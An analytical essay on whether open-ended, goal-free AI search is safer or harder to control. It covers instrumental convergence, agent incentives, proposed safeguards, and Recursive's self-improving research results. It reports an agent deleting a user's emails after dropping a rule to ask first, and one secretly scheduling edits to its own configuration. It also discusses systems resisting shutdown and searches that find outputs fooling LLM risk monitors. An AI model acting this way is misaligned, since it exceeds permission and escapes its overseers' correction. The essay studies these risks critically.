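ACES mislabeled puzzles and the NetHack agent found the Oracle by hallucinating, though nobody intended either. These surprises did no harm because they happened inside a computer. Similar surprises would matter more in a system that could run laboratory equipment or deploy its own software. Researchers disagree about whether dropping the fixed goal would make such a system safer.

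The best-known worry about AI concerns fixed goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. In the standard illustration, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser takes over the planet's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. If the danger comes from pursuing a single wrong goal without limit, a system that maximises nothing in particular might seem to avoid it.

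### Who thinks it is safer

No one appears to have argued in print that open-ended search algorithms are easier to control than searches with a goal. The closest argument is in an essay by the AI researcher Goertzel (2015), who criticises Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for treating the dangers of reward-maximising AI as dangers of AI in general. Goertzel prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's concept of "open-ended intelligence", in which intelligence grows through self-organisation, without being directed by a goal given in advance. Such a mind revises its goals as it develops, so Goertzel thinks a superintelligence is very unlikely to devote itself to something as stupid as making paperclips, and that the dangers therefore "no longer appear to loom so large".

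Goertzel argues that self-organising minds are less dangerous, but he does not claim that people could control them. He expects that attempts to hold an advanced AI to its original goals will fail, and admits that he relies on an intuition nobody can prove. Someone who accepted his whole description could still be alarmed, because a system that revises its goals may also abandon the safe ones.

Kenneth Stanley took a more cautious position in a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*. According to *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates a review*, Stanley expects a superintelligence to have many interests, so that taking extreme measures for one would harm the others too much. But he called open-endedness "a different kind of danger" and tentatively suggested that people should have to approve a system's biggest decisions. The reviewer objects that an exploring system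 would presumably also resist being turned off and gather resources for its explorations. This is a serious objection, because more computing power would serve nearly all of a system's interests, so having many interests would not deter it from gathering more.

### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search is hard to control because the designer influences it indirectly. Setting its incentives is more like regulating an economy than designing a product. The agents it produces may also have *agent incentives*, goals of their own that differ from what the search rewards. For example, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use birth control. Hunger kept their ancestors alive, but in rich countries obesity now kills more people than starvation does.

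Ecoffet and colleagues see a possible benefit in this gap. They argue that if people had ruthlessly maximised reproduction, love, justice and creativity would have disappeared as inefficient. An open-ended search might similarly produce agents that are better than the rule that selected them. This is probably the best reason to doubt that tighter control is always safer. However, it relies on one case, human evolution, judged by the species that benefited from it, and human intelligence has harmed many other species.

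The evidence on steering living systems is mixed too. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Breeders could choose the parents of every generation, but nobody could do that for the toads once they were loose. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and mostly propose experiments.

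### The risks and the proposed safeguards

*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, gives a longer list of risks. This list overlaps with the one from Hughes and colleagues, who say that safety research must proceed alongside work on open-endedness. The table combines the two lists.

| Risk | Why an open-ended system might cause it | Proposed safeguards |
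|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | It keeps producing things unlike earlier ones, some of them possibly dangerous | Monitoring throughout the run, limits on real-world actions |
| Loss of guidance | It often has no clear objective to correct, and old rules may not suit new skills | People filter what the search builds on |
| Drifting values | Its behaviour changes after testing | Repeated testing and retraining |
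| Loss of understanding | Its products become too complex for people to assess | Interpretability tools, systems designed to teach their users, limits on complexity |
| Poor traceability | Small early differences grow, so a run is hard to repeat or explain | Readable records of the system's reasoning |
| Harmful interactions | Parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together | Attacking the whole system in tests to find its weaknesses |
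| Social disruption | Inventions arrive faster than institutions can adapt | Audits, public consultation, rules that can change quickly |
| Waste | Long runs may yield nothing useful | Adjustable limits on resources |

Sheth and colleagues derive unpredictability from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which an observer who stops learning faces ever greater surprises. An observer who keeps learning predicts better, but the surprises need not get smaller. Suppose that after ten artifacts the observer's expected error is 2 for the eleventh and 5 for the twentieth, and that after nineteen artifacts the error for the twentieth has fallen to 3. Studying the history has helped, as the definition requires, but the twentieth artifact is still more surprising when it arrives than the eleventh was.

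An unpredictable artifact isn't necessarily harmful. An endless series of surprising pictures, for example, would endanger nobody. Sheth and colleagues therefore define a safety failure separately, as a case where one artifact stays within a risk threshold and a later one exceeds it. They acknowledge that their similar condition for a failure of alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their argument is a good reason to keep testing a system as it changes, but the danger of later artifacts depends on what the system makes and what it can act on.

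Their real-world examples are less convincing as evidence about open-endedness. An agent called OpenClaw deleted emails from a user's inbox after its software ran short of working memory and discarded an instruction to ask first. In another reported case, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. In the first case, the agent was doing an ordinary task and lost a safety rule, which could happen to any agent that works for a long time. The second case is closer to the concern about drifting values, because the agent was changing the text meant to guide it. Their example of waste is FunSearch, which took about a million iterations to find a useful packing rule, but that search had a fixed score.

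Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They cite OpenClaw's public registry of add-on skills, which reportedly grew to more than 5,400 entries within 60 days and in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Without a slower registry for comparison, the example can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

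Several of the safeguards would make the search less open-ended. One proposal would let it explore only near behaviour already known to be safe, which could exclude unusual stepping stones. Another would use a language model to judge risk, but a long search can find outputs that fool the model, as happened with Rainbow Teaming's classifier. Sheth and colleagues also suggest overseers that evolve along with the system, but people would then have to check the overseers too. Restricting what a system can do outside a sandbox seems more dependable, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the system will invent.

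Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple test of whether a search can avoid danger, in which novelty search must find as many new robot controllers as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. An ordinary minimal criterion would not be enough, because it can reject a controller only after the robot has crashed. That is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would already be damaged. The search would need to recognise a bad controller before trying it, even though it is looking for controllers unlike any it has tried.

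### The loop still selects

An open-ended search always favours some candidates over others, even though it may have no final goal. Whatever helps a candidate enter the archive and become a parent tends to spread, whether or not the designer wanted it, as the false labels did in ACES.

In the debate with Shapira, Stanley called survival a constraint on evolution rather than an objective, because the first cell had already achieved it. Such a pass-or-fail test doesn't push a lineage any further once it has passed, but it can still reward harmful behaviour, as Tierra's parasites showed. A search that kept any software agent still running after a week would favour agents that were hard to shut down, even though nobody had given them that goal.

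One advantage of having no single target is that novelty search doesn't keep pushing towards the same mistaken goal, because novelty wears off. However, the agents that an open-ended search produces can still pursue fixed goals. Every agent in POET learns to raise its own score, even though POET as a whole has no fixed objective. A novelty search over very capable agents might even keep a paperclip maximiser because nothing in the archive behaved like it, and the problem that Bostrom describes could then return.

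### What an inspector can learn from the evaluator

A novelty rule is the easiest evaluator to read, because an inspector can see the descriptor, the distance formula and the archive, and can recompute every score. In the maze, the inspector can predict before the search runs any further that it will favour robots that stop far from earlier stopping places, but not which places they will reach or how. The inspector can also tell from the descriptor what the rule ignores. If it records only the final position, a robot that repeatedly rams a wall on its way scores the same as one that reaches the same position without hitting anything.

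A model's judgement of interest is much harder to interpret. The inspector can examine the prompt and past verdicts, and test the model on examples that people have rated. None of this reveals a stable rule, and Sternlicht and colleagues found that a small change to the prompt can reverse many verdicts. The model can explain a verdict, but the explanation may not describe what produced it. An error rate measured on today's candidates may also be wrong for the stranger ones that the search reaches later.

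An inspector can check a benchmark score by reading the tasks and scoring code and repeating the test. Sheth and colleagues argue that a fixed reward makes a system more predictable, because high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely than low-scoring behaviour. They are right about the score, but an inspector still can't tell from the reward how the system will earn it, as with the fusion controller that strained its reactor. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an inspector could calculate each agent's chance of becoming a parent but would have to read the code and logs to find out whether a high score was genuine.

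An archive that records each candidate's parents can help explain a result afterwards. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing how well it helps with prediction by copying a search partway through and continuing the copies with different random numbers. Inspecting the search at that point is informative if the copies go on to find similar things, but if they diverge widely, even a complete record of the past is little help in predicting what comes next.

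### Recursive and its first results

Some of the people who wrote about these risks are now building self-improving AI. Jeff Clune, who wrote the 2020 paper with Ecoffet and Lehman, and Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors, co-founded Recursive, which came out of secrecy in May 2026. It had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. The company says the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. It plans to automate AI research first and then other sciences. In July it announced a $410 million agreement to run its system on Amazon's cloud. Amazon (2026) quotes Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, as saying that the company's advantage "will compound" as its research loops run autonomously.

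Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports record results on three benchmarks.

| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model in five minutes (error in bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a set standard (seconds, lower is better) | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Speed up 235 programs for graphics processors (score, 1 is the estimated limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

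The system proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. It can follow many lines of research at once and combine the promising ones. On the first task, it also started from a much weaker program and lowered the error from 1.059 to 0.9344. That is slightly better than the best solution from a public project involving dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive notes that the underlying models may already have been trained on some of that project's techniques.

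These improvements are real, but they come from searches with fixed objectives. Recursive says it chose the benchmarks partly because they had clear metrics and it could protect the evaluators against cheating. The results therefore can't show whether an open-ended system is controllable when nobody has a good score for what it should produce. Socher (2026), in a July talk also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, described the first benchmark as an important milestone but "not actual RSI", or recursive self-improvement. In Socher's view, RSI would require an AI to recognise its own shortcomings and update its whole system, including its training. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related speed test, says methods found this way may not work in larger models.

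In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune accepts that the risks are "tremendous" and that open-ended algorithms "can surprise us", but gives three reasons for continuing. Superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, and Clune thinks such benefits outweigh the risks. Clune also believes that somebody will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those working on it. Finally, open-ended methods can make AI safer by finding unexpected weaknesses, as Rainbow Teaming does.

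The essay doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so readers can't check its claim that the benefits are greater. The argument from inevitability also leaves out timing. Even if self-improving AI is certain to arrive, Recursive, as another well-funded company, could bring it sooner and leave less time for safety research. Its own safety work would have to more than make up for that lost time. Clune says that the company will prioritise safety and increase that work as the technology grows more powerful, but doesn't say what result would make it stop.

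The claim that open-ended methods can help with safety has better support. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) suggested quality-diversity and open-ended evolution as possible tools for safety research, and Rainbow Teaming has since put the idea into practice. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but argue that the risks of open-ended systems still need study. Rainbow Teaming attacks a model that changes only when people repair its faults, whereas a self-improving system could develop new faults after each round of tests.
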